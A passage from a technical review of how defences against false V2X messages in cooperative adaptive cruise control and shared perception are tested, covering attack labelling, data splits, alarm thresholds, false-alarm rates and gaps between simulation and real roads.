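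Four attack runs had fewer collisions than the run without attacks, but this doesn't mean that the attacks made the roads safer. All eleven runs used one traffic scenario and the same random seeds. If one car brakes or sets off at a different moment, it and the cars behind it reach the next junction at a different time. Some collisions then disappear and others occur, even if the overall risk hasn't changed. In the acceleration run, the total fell by four even though three crashes were linked to false messages.

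Near misses may also increase when collisions don't. With false vehicle dimensions, encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision rose from 794 to 861, while collisions stayed at 66. That rise is about 1.6 standard deviations by the same rough calculation, so it is only weak evidence of a real increase.

There were 66 collisions without any attack, more than one a minute, so the simulated applications were already dangerous. Possible reasons are the low rate of one message a second and the disabled safe-speed check. The totals are therefore useful for comparing runs but not for estimating crash rates on real roads.

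Each run took three to four hours. Repeating the eleven cases with five seeds would take about eight days on one machine, and running each of the 76 profiles separately with five seeds would take nearly two months. A practical approach is to test the detector against many attacks on saved logs, then run the most harmful ones in a closed loop with several seeds.

### Labelling the messages

The easiest way to label attack messages is to mark every message from an attacking vehicle, but this fails for clustered attacks. RECAP's clustered attack has five two-second bursts in a 30-second run, so two-thirds of the attacker's messages are not attacks and would be labelled wrongly.

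*Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* uses a stricter labelling method that compares each message with the ground truth. If the simulation includes sensor errors, as in VeReMi Extension, almost every honest message also differs slightly from it, so the labeller has to compare each message with the vehicle's sensor readings instead.

Hermann and colleagues label a message as an attack only if at least one value deviates by more than a set threshold. This avoids penalising a detector for missing errors too small to matter, but the threshold affects the results. If the threshold is 0.1 m/s² and a false acceleration error grows by 0.02 m/s² every second, messages from the first five seconds of the attack are labelled honest. Any detections in that time count as false alarms. An oscillating error of up to 0.5 m/s² falls below the same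 threshold about 13% of the time, so its label keeps switching between attack and honest.

It is better to store the data needed for labelling and let users choose the labelling rule. Gaber and colleagues record the true state, the value before the attack, the transmitted value and the attack label, as well as the application's decision and any collision. They count blocked messages separately because a message that was never sent has no line in the log. Labelling gaps is harder with European status messages, which vehicles send at varying intervals, so the log has to record when each one was due.

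### Harmless faults that look like attacks

A message can be wrong or missing without an attacker. Several common faults closely resemble the attacks in RACCON's scheme:

| Fault | Where it is most common | Attack it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Lost messages | among tall buildings, behind large vehicles | jamming |
| Late messages | busy radio channels | replay |
| Noisy position or speed | streets where buildings block satellite signals | random error |
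| Ageing or badly calibrated sensor | any condition | constant error |
| Skidding or spinning wheels | snow, ice, wet roads | clustered error |

Lost messages also set off RACCON's fallback. If a vehicle sends ten messages a second and 10% are lost at random, one is lost every second on average. A defence that waits for three losses in a row would still react about once every two minutes. Real losses come in runs, for example while a bus blocks the path, so long gaps are more frequent than random loss would produce. A tester should therefore take the pattern of losses from a network simulator or a road measurement instead of deleting messages at random.

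Skidding, like a steep climb, makes a message false without any attack, because CACC transmits the intended acceleration. A driver on packed snow may brake for a deceleration of 4 m/s² when the tyres can manage only 2 m/s². The message then understates the true acceleration by 2 m/s², which looks like an attempt to make the following vehicle drop back. If the wheels spin when the car sets off, the message overstates the acceleration, which looks like an attack meant to cause a collision.

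Pesé and colleagues expect sensor faults to affect only a few readings, whereas attacks last longer. This difference helps to identify brief glitches, but not a sensor that has drifted for months. They suggest updating the detector's thresholds as sensors age and roads change. *Physics joins AI* (Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned detector with a check of physical consistency, which helps to separate malfunctions from attacks. However, a constant sensor error and a constant false value can be identical in a single car's messages. The dataset therefore needs one label for whether a value is wrong and another for the cause, since only an attack should lead to a misbehaviour report.

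Fault-tolerant controllers do not solve the security problem. Boddupalli and colleagues point out that these controllers assume a particular pattern of random noise or loss, which an attacker has no reason to follow. Conversely, a defence that performs well against attacks in clean data may raise constant false alarms on an icy street.

The faults have to match each condition, and every condition needs attacks, or a learned detector can score well just by recognising the weather. The tester can avoid this by making three versions of every drive: one clean, one with the faults typical of that condition, and one with the same faults plus attacks. Comparing the first two versions shows how many false alarms the faults cause, and the third shows whether the defence can still detect attacks when those faults are present.

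## Training the defence, setting its alarm threshold and scoring it

Once the data contain attacks and faults, researchers train the defence on one part of the recordings, choose the alarm threshold, and score the defence on another part. The score depends heavily on how they divide the recordings, how many of the test messages are false, and whether they count alarms or crashes.

### Splitting the recordings

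Boddupalli and colleagues split RACCON's pooled samples 80-20 into training and test data, but don't describe how they assigned them. If they used the simplest method, assigning each sample at random, both parts would contain near-copies, because there are 100 samples a second. A test sample's two nearest neighbours are 0.01 s away, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training data would be 1 − 0.2² = 96%. The test would then mainly measure whether the model can fill gaps of a hundredth of a second.

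A random split can hide large differences between models. Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPEST*, trained four neural networks to recognise drivers from steering, pedal and other signals recorded in real vehicles. With a random split, all four picked the right person out of 45 truck drivers more than 99.8% of the time. When they trained on the first 80% of each drive and tested on the rest, the scores ranged from 33% to 91%. On a second dataset, with ten drivers and four drives each, they held out one whole drive at a time for testing, and the scores fell to between 17% and 66%.

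A random split probably does less damage to RACCON, because its predictor learns the output of a fixed formula that doesn't depend on who drives ahead, and a small network is unlikely to memorise 1.7 million samples. But the designers set the alarm threshold partly from the predictor's errors on honest driving. If a random split makes those errors look too small, the threshold will be too low for the road, and the defence will raise more false alarms than expected.

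Each way of splitting answers a different question:

| Test data | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Random samples | the model can interpolate between neighbouring samples |
| Last part of every drive | it still works a few minutes later, with the same driver and road |
| Whole drives | it works on a new occasion |
| All drives by certain people | it works behind unfamiliar drivers |
| A separate area | it works on unfamiliar roads |
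| A whole condition | it works in weather or light that nobody recorded |

A tester who splits a drive by time should discard perhaps ten seconds at the split, because the samples on either side are also nearly identical. Stationary vehicles cause a similar problem. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023), which predicts mobile data rates from more than 3,000 km of test drives, leaves out stretches where the vehicles were parked, because nearly identical samples can make predictions look more accurate than they are. Waits at red lights in RACCON's urban drives would have the same effect.

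Splitting data by driver is already normal in some driving research. *Can we Estimate Truck Accident Risk from Telemetric Data using Machine Learning?* (2020) explains that a model tested on random samples could recognise a driver and recall whether that person later had an accident. *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset for identifying driving styles, assigns 212 drivers to training, 45 to validation and 45 to testing. It also compares drivers under matched conditions, so that differences in weather or traffic aren't mistaken for differences in style.

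Hermann and colleagues chose separate training and test areas for VeReMi NextGen, so a detector cannot raise its score by learning the layout of particular junctions. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes research showing how much this can matter for software that draws road maps from camera images. Scores dropped significantly when the test roads were in a different area from the training roads, and some earlier conclusions about the best design became doubtful. NextGen's two areas still share the same simulated driver rules and the same 15 attack types, so a detector trained on examples of attacks also needs a test on an attack type left out of its training data.

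Leaving out a whole condition is the toughest of these tests, and RACCON's data would suit it well. A tester would train on 23 conditions, test on the missing one and repeat this 24 times, which takes little compute with a small network. The results would indicate how the defence performs in conditions that the grid doesn't include, such as fog. Leaving out all six snow conditions at once would be even tougher, because a model can learn a lot about snow at night from snow by day.

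A suspiciously good result is often the first sign of a bad split between training and test data. One engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70-30. The score was unexpectedly high in situations with very little training data. If a defence does best in the condition with the fewest distinct drives, the split is worth checking.

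Outsiders can check a split only if they know where each sample came from. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines 128 standard time-series datasets and finds that in 41 of them the test data are not independent of the training data. Another 65 lack the information needed to check whether the two parts share a source. RACCON's published description also lacks this information, because it doesn't identify the drivers.

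### Choosing the type of model

Boddupalli and colleagues compared five types of model for the predictor, which estimates acceleration. A random forest, a support vector machine and a plain neural network use only the current inputs, while a time-delay network and a network with memory (LSTM) also use past values. Averaged over six conditions of driving without attacks, the time-delay network was the most accurate, with an error of 0.018 m/s². The random forest's error was 0.104 m/s² and the plain network's was 0.131 m/s², while the support vector machine and the LSTM were much worse. The researchers then dropped the random forest because its predictions stayed flat when the true acceleration changed slightly.

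Under attack, the ranking of the two remaining networks reversed. With a constant false acceleration of +0.1 m/s², a car using the time-delay network spent 63.22% of the time with a headway below 0.55 s, exactly as long as a car with no defence. With the plain network, the headway never fell that low. Boddupalli and colleagues suggest that the time-delay network learned accidental patterns in the sequence of values. A simpler explanation is that the time-delay network follows recent values, and those values are false soon after an attack begins.

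The lowest error on honest driving is therefore a bad criterion for choosing a normal-behaviour model. Designers also need to test candidate models on attacks, and should use different attacks for the final score. Boddupalli and colleagues used a clustered error of −0.8 m/s² both to choose the network and to demonstrate the finished defence. RECAP's recordings are split more suitably, with 60% for training, 20% for validation (choosing models and settings) and 20% for testing.

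### One model or 24

A designer can train one model on pooled data from all conditions or a separate model for each. Boddupalli and colleagues tried both in their preprint. Each cell below gives the pooled model's average error, then the separate model's, in m/s². Bold marks the nine conditions where the pooled model had the larger error.

| | Clear | Windy | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, day | 0.044 / 0.045 | 0.058 / 0.059 | 0.051 / 0.070 | **0.131 / 0.130** |
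| Highway, night | 0.068 / 0.071 | 0.091 / 0.098 | 0.073 / 0.082 | 0.084 / 0.087 |
| Suburban, day | 0.178 / 0.193 | **0.121 / 0.103** | 0.119 / 0.125 | **0.141 / 0.038** |
| Suburban, night | 0.119 / 0.133 | **0.212 / 0.110** | **0.140 / 0.101** | **0.096 / 0.074** |
| Urban, day | 0.050 / 0.212 | **0.016 / 0.005** | 0.056 / 0.081 | 0.051 / 0.084 |
| Urban, night | 0.052 / 0.053 | **0.042 / 0.034** | **0.140 / 0.051** | 0.038 / 0.059 |

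Boddupalli and colleagues concluded that one pooled model is sufficient. They call the difference insignificant even where the pooled model did worse, as on a snowy suburban night (an error of 0.096 against 0.074). But the pooled model's error is almost four times as large on a snowy suburban day and nearly three times as large on a rainy urban night. The published version of the paper omits this comparison.

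The pooled model and the separate models have practically the same average error over all 24 conditions, at 0.090 and 0.087. The pooled model is slightly better on highways and in cities, but in the suburbs its average error is 0.141, against 0.110 for the separate models. Suburban driving mixes highway speeds with city stops, so a pooled model with no input for terrain may have trouble distinguishing the two.

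Some of the differences are probably accidents of training. The separate model for a clear urban day has an error of 0.212, four times that of the pooled model, although it was trained on the same type of driving it was tested on. Networks start from random values, so training can produce different results each time, and the researchers would have to train each model several times to find out which differences are real. Excluding the clear urban day, the average error is 0.092 for the pooled model and 0.082 for the separate ones.

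A pooled model is simpler to maintain and doesn't require the car to detect the current condition before choosing a model. The car must still detect the condition when using RACCON, though, because RACCON's alarm threshold depends on it.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Boddupalli and colleagues set the threshold in three steps. They found a range in which the defence caught nearly all false messages, narrowed it by counting false alarms in attack-free driving, and then tested how small an attacker's error had to be to go unnoticed. For a windy highway by day, they chose 0.15 m/s². The preprint lists the alternatives. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the smallest error that should set off an alarm. This is the threshold divided by 0.66, because the CACC formula multiplies the transmitted acceleration by 0.66.

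| Threshold (m/s²) | False alarms, share of honest samples | Smallest constant error caught, continuous attack | Smallest constant error caught, single messages | Expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 2.96% | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.18 | 10.74% | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 0.15 | 11.91% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.13 | 21.2% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.12 | 58.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

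The designers wanted to catch every error large enough to affect the car noticeably. They set the lower limit for such errors at 0.04 m/s² for a continuous attack, 0.1 for a clustered one and 5.0 for single messages. Thresholds of 0.18 and above miss continuous errors between 0.04 and 0.3, so 0.15 gave the fewest false alarms of the settings that met all three limits.

The evidence for that choice is weaker than it looks. In the upper rows, the smallest error caught agrees well with the formula. At 0.15, the defence supposedly detects a continuous error of 0.01 m/s², which changes the controller's output by less than 0.007 m/s². This may be possible because the error builds up as the following vehicle slowly drifts out of position. But the lowest rows contain the value 0, meaning the defence "caught" an attack that changed nothing. Those detections must be false alarms that happened to occur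 during a simulated attack, and the one at 0.01 may be too. If so, a threshold of 0.20 would have detected attacks about as well, with a quarter of the false alarms. A tester can avoid the problem by counting an attack as detected only if it raises clearly more alarms than the same stretch of driving without it.

The false-alarm rate jumps from 21.2% to 58.1% when the threshold falls from 0.13 to 0.12 m/s², so 37% of the samples must have an error between those two values. The predictor was probably off by a nearly constant amount during steady driving. The chosen threshold is only 0.02 m/s² above this range, so a small drift in the car's sensors could push the false-alarm rate from 12% to more than 50%.

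The preprint's two tables are also inconsistent. If 58.1% of samples have an error above 0.12 m/s², the average error is at least 0.581 × 0.12 = 0.070 m/s², but the pooled model's average for this condition is 0.058 m/s² and the separate model's is 0.059 m/s². The researchers may have used different recordings or a retrained network for the two tables.

The pooled model does worst on windy suburban nights, where its average error of 0.212 m/s² exceeds the 0.15 m/s² threshold for the windy highway. RACCON stores a separate threshold for each condition, and if errors are spread in the same way in both places, the suburban one would have to be about 0.15 × 0.212/0.058 = 0.55 m/s² to keep false alarms at 12%. An attacker could then add up to 0.83 m/s² to the transmitted acceleration without triggering an alarm, compared with 0.23 m/s² on the highway.

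At 100 samples a second, 11.91% amounts to about 12 flagged samples a second, or 43,000 an hour. If flags were independent, waiting for three in a row would cut the rate to 0.17% and delay the response by only 0.02 s. But prediction errors last much longer than 0.03 s, so most false flags would remain under this rule. It would be useful to group flags that follow one another closely and report the number and length of these episodes, but neither version of the paper does this.

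A false alarm does less harm with RACCON than with many other defences, because the car neither warns the driver nor flags the leading vehicle as malicious. Boddupalli and colleagues mention the extra computing as the main drawback, but the car also loses the radio's advance warning until the alarm clears.

### When almost every message is honest

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of false messages that the defence catches. Precision depends on how common false messages are. The table assumes that a defence catches every false message and wrongly flags 11.91% of the honest ones:

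| Share of messages that are false | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 74% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% |

In the last row, 10,000 messages produce one correct alarm and 1,191 false ones. The defence is the same in all four rows.

Test data contain far more attacks than traffic is likely to. Attackers make up 30% of vehicles in the VeReMi Extension and 20% in NextGen. Van der Heijden and colleagues stress that the share of attackers in a dataset doesn't indicate the share on the road. They contrast this with medical testing, where doctors can estimate how common a disease is, and expect misbehaviour detection to need its own measures. False alarms per hour of honest driving is a good candidate because it doesn't depend on the share of attackers.

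RACCON's measured precision was much lower than 74%. Boddupalli and colleagues falsified about 25% of messages in bursts, with an error that followed a sine wave. At thresholds of 0.1 to 0.2, the defence caught nearly all the false messages, but its precision was only 0.25 to 0.35. A precision of 0.35 means that for every 25 false messages caught, the defence also flagged about 46 of the 75 honest ones, or 62%. The best reported F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was about 0.4 across conditions. A device that flagged every message would have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score would also be 0.4.

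The defence is probably more useful than this comparison suggests. Each burst leaves the following vehicle slightly out of position, so genuine messages that arrive just afterwards also cause unusual accelerations. Alarms at those moments count as errors even though the attack caused them. Counting the attack as one event, detected or missed, would remove this effect.

F1 and accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct) can also leave the false-alarm rate unclear, even when both are reported. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* reports both for a detector that has to work with incomplete messages. With 20% of the values missing at random, it reached an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 score of 0.88 against cars that kept reporting the same false position. These scores imply that about 66% of the test samples were attacks that the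 detector caught and 18% were mistakes. The false-alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if every mistake was a missed attack, to more than half of the honest samples, if every mistake was a false alarm.

Testing only with random gaps in the data can miss a detector's weaknesses. In the same study, the detector handled random gaps better than a conventional classifier but was highly vulnerable to attackers who placed false values where data were already missing.

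### What happens to the following vehicle

A detection score doesn't show whether anyone would have crashed. Gaber and colleagues point out that F2MD, the tool behind the VeReMi Extension, was evaluated on detection and reporting rather than on how vehicles moved. Boddupalli and colleagues included movement in their evaluation of RACCON. Under the same attacks, they compared a car with RACCON, one that switched to ACC after an alarm, and one with no defence. The target headway was between 0.55 and 0.75 s.

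| Error or fault | RACCON | Switch to ACC | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing, +0.3t, continuous | on target | above 0.75 s for 46% of the time | below 0.55 s for 85%, collision |
| Constant, +0.8 m/s², clustered | on target | above for 49% | below for 74%, collision |
| Constant, +2.0 m/s², single messages | on target | above for 45% | on target |
| Growing, −0.3t, continuous | on target | above for 45%, longest 1.56 s | above for 78%, longest 1.79 s |
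| Constant, −0.8 m/s², clustered | on target | above for 45%, longest 1.55 s | above for 81%, longest 1.54 s |
| Messages blocked for 5 s at a time | on target | above for 45% | below for 3% |

RACCON's longest headway in any of these runs was 0.65 s. Switching to ACC also prevented every collision but left large gaps. The undefended car may be too vulnerable in this simulation, since its reaction to small constant errors doesn't match the CACC formula. The comparison with ACC is therefore more informative.

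In the ACC column, the car spent 44 to 49% of the time above 0.75 s, whether the attack altered single messages or every message. This suggests that one alarm was enough to keep the car in ACC for a long period. The papers don't state when it could return to CACC. If it had returned after a few seconds of consistent messages, it would have lost less road space, and RACCON's advantage would have been smaller.

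RACCON's perfect column is also weak evidence that its detector works. The simulated sensors have no noise, so the acceleration the car calculates from them after an alarm is almost as good as an uncorrupted message. A device that raised an alarm at every sample would probably have stayed on target too. The evaluation lacks a comparison with a car that ignores the radio and always uses this calculation. Such a car would do badly with real, noisy sensors, so adding realistic noise to the simulation would show how much the radio and the detector each contribute.

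In steady driving, the CACC formula gives a headway of 0.55 s plus 1 m divided by the speed, which is 0.65 s at 10 m/s and rises quickly at lower speeds. If the longest headway was 0.65 s, the following car probably never went slower than 10 m/s (36 km/h). If so, the table contains no example of the leading vehicle stopping, although a sudden stop is the worst case that RACCON's plausibility checker is designed for.

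Boddupalli and colleagues also ran nine oscillating attacks taken from two earlier papers on detecting false messages in CACC. They did not run the detectors from those papers. They assumed that such detectors would trigger a switch to ACC, and compared RACCON only with that switch. It remains open whether RACCON detects attacks better than those detectors.

For RECAP, which also has to deal with false speeds and positions, Boddupalli and colleagues added a comparison between the path of the defended car under attack and that of an ordinary CACC car that was not attacked. Across 72 attacks, RECAP's average deviation was around 0.02 m in position and 0.005 m/s² in acceleration. The undefended car was typically 8 to 10 m out of position, and 200 m in the worst case. Errors larger than the gap between the cars are hard to interpret, since the simulation may have continued after a collision.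 Boddupalli and colleagues report a small number of false alarms but give no rate.

In one RECAP test, a simple checker made a car less safe than no defence at all, which is why a comparison with an undefended car is essential. The attacker added only 0.005 m/s² to the reported acceleration and adjusted the reported speed to match. The undefended car hardly reacted. The checker accepted whichever two of the three reported values (position, speed and acceleration) agreed with each other, so it rejected the true position as false, and the headway of the car using it fell below 0.55 s.

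### CARdea's false alarms per hour

CARdea, the 2026 detector that Pesé and colleagues tested on 108 hours of simulated traffic, works in two stages. A quick check inside the car compares reported positions, speeds and accelerations in groups of ten messages. It labels the clear cases and passes doubtful groups to a learned classifier, which can run at the roadside or in the cloud. In the main reported result, CARdea caught 95.35% of false data with a false-alarm rate of 0.55%.

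A neighbouring car that sends ten messages a second sends 36,000 an hour. If 0.55% of these raised a false alarm, a driver would get 198 false alarms an hour from every honest neighbour, and nearly 4,000 with 20 neighbours in range. The real figure could be lower, because the 0.55% applies only to the groups that the quick check passed on, which were 3 to 18% of the total depending on the attack and the values compared. At 15%, the classifier would cause about 30 false alarms an hour per neighbour. The figure could also be higher, because the quick check wrongly flagged about 5.5% of groups when it compared acceleration with speed, adding another 198 an hour from 3,600 groups.

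According to the paper's summary, the headline figures are averages over seven attack types, but the twelve results behind them cover only four. The three omitted types include a stealthy attack designed to stay just within the quick check's limits.

Some of the detection rates may also be averages over honest and false messages. In one test with false accelerations, a neural network is listed as catching 50.00% of false messages with almost no false alarms. Its F1 score should then be about 67%, unless false messages were extremely rare, but it is listed as 49%. The numbers fit much better if the network never raised an alarm and the table averages its 100% on honest messages with its 0% on false ones. The best classifier's 52% in the same test would then mean that it caught only about 5% of the false messages. This result matters most for close following, because acceleration is the value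 that CACC takes from the radio.

The quick check takes 0.10 ms on a small, cheap computer. But it needs ten messages, which take one second to collect, nearly twice CACC's headway. During that second, a false acceleration value of +2 m/s² would make the following vehicle accelerate by up to 1.32 m/s² and bring it at most 0.7 m closer. That is tolerable in steady traffic, but much less so if the leading vehicle is braking hard at the same time.

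### Reporting by condition and by drive

Testers should report the worst condition alongside the average over conditions. RACCON's pooled predictor has an average error of 0.090 m/s², but its error on windy suburban nights, the worst condition, is 0.212 m/s², so the defence is much weaker there than on average. The worst of 24 results is also partly due to chance, so testers should record new drives in that condition and measure the error again before redesigning anything.

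Boddupalli and colleagues recorded all 24 conditions but present results only for a clear highway by day, so RECAP's results don't allow such a comparison. The test part of that recording is a fifth of about 15 minutes, or about three minutes, which is long enough for only six 30 s attack runs that don't overlap. The 72 attacks therefore differ far more in what the attacker does than in how the leading vehicle drives.

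Averages also need uncertainty intervals based on the variation between drives. Suppose four drives in the same condition, each with three minutes of test data, have false-alarm rates of 2%, 6%, 10% and 30%. The average is 12%. Treating all 72,000 samples as independent gives a 95% interval of 11.8 to 12.2%, which is far too narrow when the drives differ so much. Treating each drive as one observation gives roughly 0 to 32%. If a condition contains only one drive, as may be the case for RACCON, the data can't show how much another drive would differ.

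A measured false-alarm rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. As a rule of thumb, if no events occur in a period, the true rate is very likely below three per period. RACCON had no false alarms at a threshold of 0.25, but if the researchers measured this on the three-minute test part of one drive, the true rate could still be as high as one a minute. To show that a defence raises less than one false alarm an hour in a given condition, a tester needs about three hours of honest driving without a false alarm. Testing all 24 conditions would take about 72 hours, 12 times the length of all RACCON's recordings.

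## From simulated results to tests on the road

The scores for RACCON, RECAP and CARdea all come from simulated driving. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways such scores can mislead. A simulator that is less demanding than the road creates false confidence, because failures never appear in it. Faults in the simulator also create false alarms, so engineers spend time on failures that no real car would have.

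Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulation and the road in tests of automated driving. Only 61 of them reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. So most of the others can't show whether, for example, a more realistic sensor image changes the result of a driving test.

### Shared perception in a mock city

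In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang and colleagues test a defence for shared perception in simulation and then on data from real cars. Each vehicle sends a map that marks every patch of road as free, occupied or unknown. If an honest vehicle reports free road where the combined sensor data contain a car, someone has probably inserted that car. If a vehicle reports an occupied patch where the combined data contain no car, someone has probably erased one.

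The paper's summary reports a detection rate of 91.5% in simulation with 3% false positives, but the detailed results show lower detection rates of 81 to 84% for each type of attack, with 2 to 6% false positives. Timing errors weakened the defence most. When the researchers delayed half of the lidar frames by 100 ms, the defence detected only 35% of inserted and 15% of erased objects, at a false-positive rate below 5%. Correcting for the delay raised detection to 60% and 40%. Position errors of up to 0.2 m lowered detection by only about three percentage points.

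To test on real data, Zhang and colleagues drove three cars with lidar, satellite positioning and V2X radio around MCity, a mock city at the University of Michigan. They recorded eight scenarios, four for attacks that insert an object and four for attacks that erase one. They ran the attacks and the defence on these recordings after retraining the object detectors on simulated data altered to resemble the MCity lidar.

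In one scenario, a car turned right on green while an attacker inserted a fake vehicle crossing its path. The fake appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped for it. Another honest car that could see that part of the road exposed the fake when it was 15 m from the victim. In a second scenario, the attacker erased a car approaching from behind as the victim pulled out. Apollo reported a collision when the defence was not used, and the defence gave a warning 2.1 seconds beforehand.

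In the other scenarios, the warning came at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. At 50 km/h, a car covers 21 m in that time and needs about 19 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². An automated car that brakes at once would just stop in time, but a driver who takes a second to react would not.

These are case studies and don't provide a detection rate to compare with the simulated one. Even if the defence succeeded in all eight scenarios, its true success rate could be as low as 69%, because a defence with that rate would succeed in all eight about 5% of the time. Eight scenarios are also far too few to compare results across weather or light conditions.

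Larger tests of shared perception, run without attacks, show that models trained on simulated data can lose much of their accuracy on real data. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews a study in which detection scores fell by up to 40% when a model moved from the simulated OPV2V data to real recordings. The review attributes this to drifting satellite positions, radio delays and sensors that differ between vehicles. In another study it reviews, adjusting a small part of the model recovered some of the lost accuracy, raising the score on a real dataset from 21.7% to 41.8%.

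### Real status messages look strange without any attack

Status messages have had a larger real-world test. Andrade Salazar, McDaniel and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Based Misbehavior Detection System for V2X Communications*, ran a detector on 22.5 million messages from four American field tests. The detector uses fixed rules instead of learning. It checks whether each value is physically possible and whether the values agree with each other, for example whether the change in position matches the reported speed. The recordings contain ordinary traffic, yet the rules flagged many messages:

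| Place | Messages | Examples of flagged or missing values |
|---|---|---|
| Ann Arbor, city | 13.1 million | 2,121 accelerations above 11.2 m/s² |
| Arlington, highway | 5.6 million | no stability-control status in 31% |
| Wyoming, interstate | 3.8 million | position accuracy too poor in 38%, no timestamps |
| Tampa, city | 34,750 | no sideways or vertical acceleration in 99.8%, vehicle too wide in 38% |

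Some of these flags probably come from errors in the rules. The detector rejects steering-wheel angles above 65°, a limit that the researchers derived from how far a car's front wheels can turn, but drivers turn the steering wheel much further than that at junctions. In Tampa, 99.78% of messages reported a height below zero, which the researchers attributed to a badly calibrated sensor. Another explanation is that the message standard measures height from a mathematical model of the earth's surface, which lies more than 20 m above sea level around Tampa, so accurate messages there should report negative heights.

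A learned defence can go wrong in the same way. If every simulated car sends complete, tidy messages, a model of normal behaviour learns that normal messages are complete and tidy.

The main concern for close following is acceleration. In a ten-second sample from Arlington, the reported acceleration disagreed throughout with the acceleration implied by the car's speed and position. RECAP relies on a similar comparison, which worked on noise-free simulator data. The sample also contains only 60 messages, while the standard rate of ten a second would give 100.

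Andrade Salazar and colleagues simulated the attacks by altering 545 messages from one car in Ann Arbor, less than a minute of driving at ten messages a second. They chose Ann Arbor partly because it had the fewest errors, so the results show the detector at its best. It caught 80% of false hard-braking reports of −4 m/s² and 97% of those of −13 m/s², but it also flagged about 21% of genuine messages, or about two a second from every neighbouring car. It caught at least 85% of false reports of a car approaching a junction, with at most about 3% false positives.

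Researchers can also model normal driving from real recordings. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2023) did this in *Anomaly Detection Against GPS Spoofing Attacks on Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, using trajectories from a Michigan roundabout, among other data. They added simulated attacks to this real traffic. The attacker makes a car on the inner lane appear to change lanes, so that a driver waiting to enter gets a false collision warning. The false path is smooth, and the attacker recalculates it every 0.4 seconds. The detector caught almost all attacks in time, with few false alarms. The researchers also tested it on weaker attacks against an automated car's positioning.

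The most direct experiment would be to train a detector on simulated status messages and test it on real ones. This seems to be missing from the literature, and new detectors are still tested on simulated data, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*. A first version would need no attacks in the real messages. A researcher could train a detector on VeReMi NextGen, run it on the 40 million messages from Modena and count the alarms. At CARdea's reported false-alarm rate of 0.55%, there would be about 220,000. If there were several million, the simulated messages would be a poor model of real ones.

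### Detectors that learn the dataset

Researchers have more real attack data for the networks inside vehicles than for V2X. In these networks, control units for the engine, brakes and other parts exchange messages over a shared cable called the CAN bus. The researchers' experience with this data is a warning for anyone who evaluates a V2X defence on a public dataset.

In *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), Lazeski, Zohner and colleagues in Darmstadt examined what learned detectors pick up from the common datasets. They trained decision trees, which people can read as a series of yes-or-no rules, and compared the rules with what a practical attacker could do. Many datasets contained only simple attacks that were easy to distinguish, and the trees learned quirks of the data instead of signs of an attack. The group calls its results preliminary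 and looked only at detectors that judge one message at a time.

*Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) gives examples of quirks in test data that can give attacks away, such as message identifiers that never occur in normal traffic. An attacker could avoid this by reusing ordinary identifiers. Recording methods can also create quirks. In the widely used Car-Hacking dataset, the car was parked during the attacks but moving during the normal recordings, so a detector could score well by recognising that the car was parked.

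That example comes from Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, who tested five detectors on seven public datasets. Two of the detectors work on decoded signals such as speed. The table shows their Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that is 100 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing:

| Dataset | CANet | CANShield |
|---|---|---|
| SynCAN (synthetic) | 86 | 84 |
| ROAD (real car on a test stand) | 17 | 50 |
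| CrySyS (real car on the road) | 27 | 12 |

Koltai and colleagues trained the detectors separately on each dataset's attack-free traffic, so the drop came from real traffic being harder, not from moving a trained model out of simulation. Real traffic was probably harder because its signals vary much more than the synthetic ones. A detector trained on SynCAN and installed in a real car would probably do worse still.

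The choice of score can hide a detector's failure. One of the other detectors reached an F1 score of 80% on a dataset where its correlation coefficient was 0. Koltai and colleagues also left out a widely cited method because its published results swapped two of the counts used to calculate the score, an error its authors confirmed.

Better recordings are one remedy. *CarDS* (2026) contains nine hours of traffic from a 2020 electric car, including advanced attacks.

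### What more simulated weather can cure

Simulation differs from the road for at least six reasons, and a designer with money to simulate more conditions needs to know which of those problems the extra conditions would fix.

| Cause | Example | Would more simulated weather help? |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | students may brake harder in a simulator than on a road | partly |
| Vehicle dynamics | a calculated following car never skids | only if the software also reduces its grip |
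| Sensors | satellite positions drift, and lidars differ between makers | partly |
| Radio | buildings and buses block several messages in a row | hardly, at 5.9 GHz |
| Message habits | real equipment omits fields and timestamps | no |
| Adapting attackers | all the false values agree with each other | no |

The best reason to simulate more weather is to study drivers, because a snowy drive in a simulator is better than none. But if people brake harder in the simulator than on the road, they will probably do so in simulated snow too, and adding conditions will repeat the error.

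Simulating more weather conditions helps with sensors only if the weather degrades all of them together, which CARLA's fog doesn't do. More weather conditions also don't account for a sensor being mounted at a different height on another model of car.

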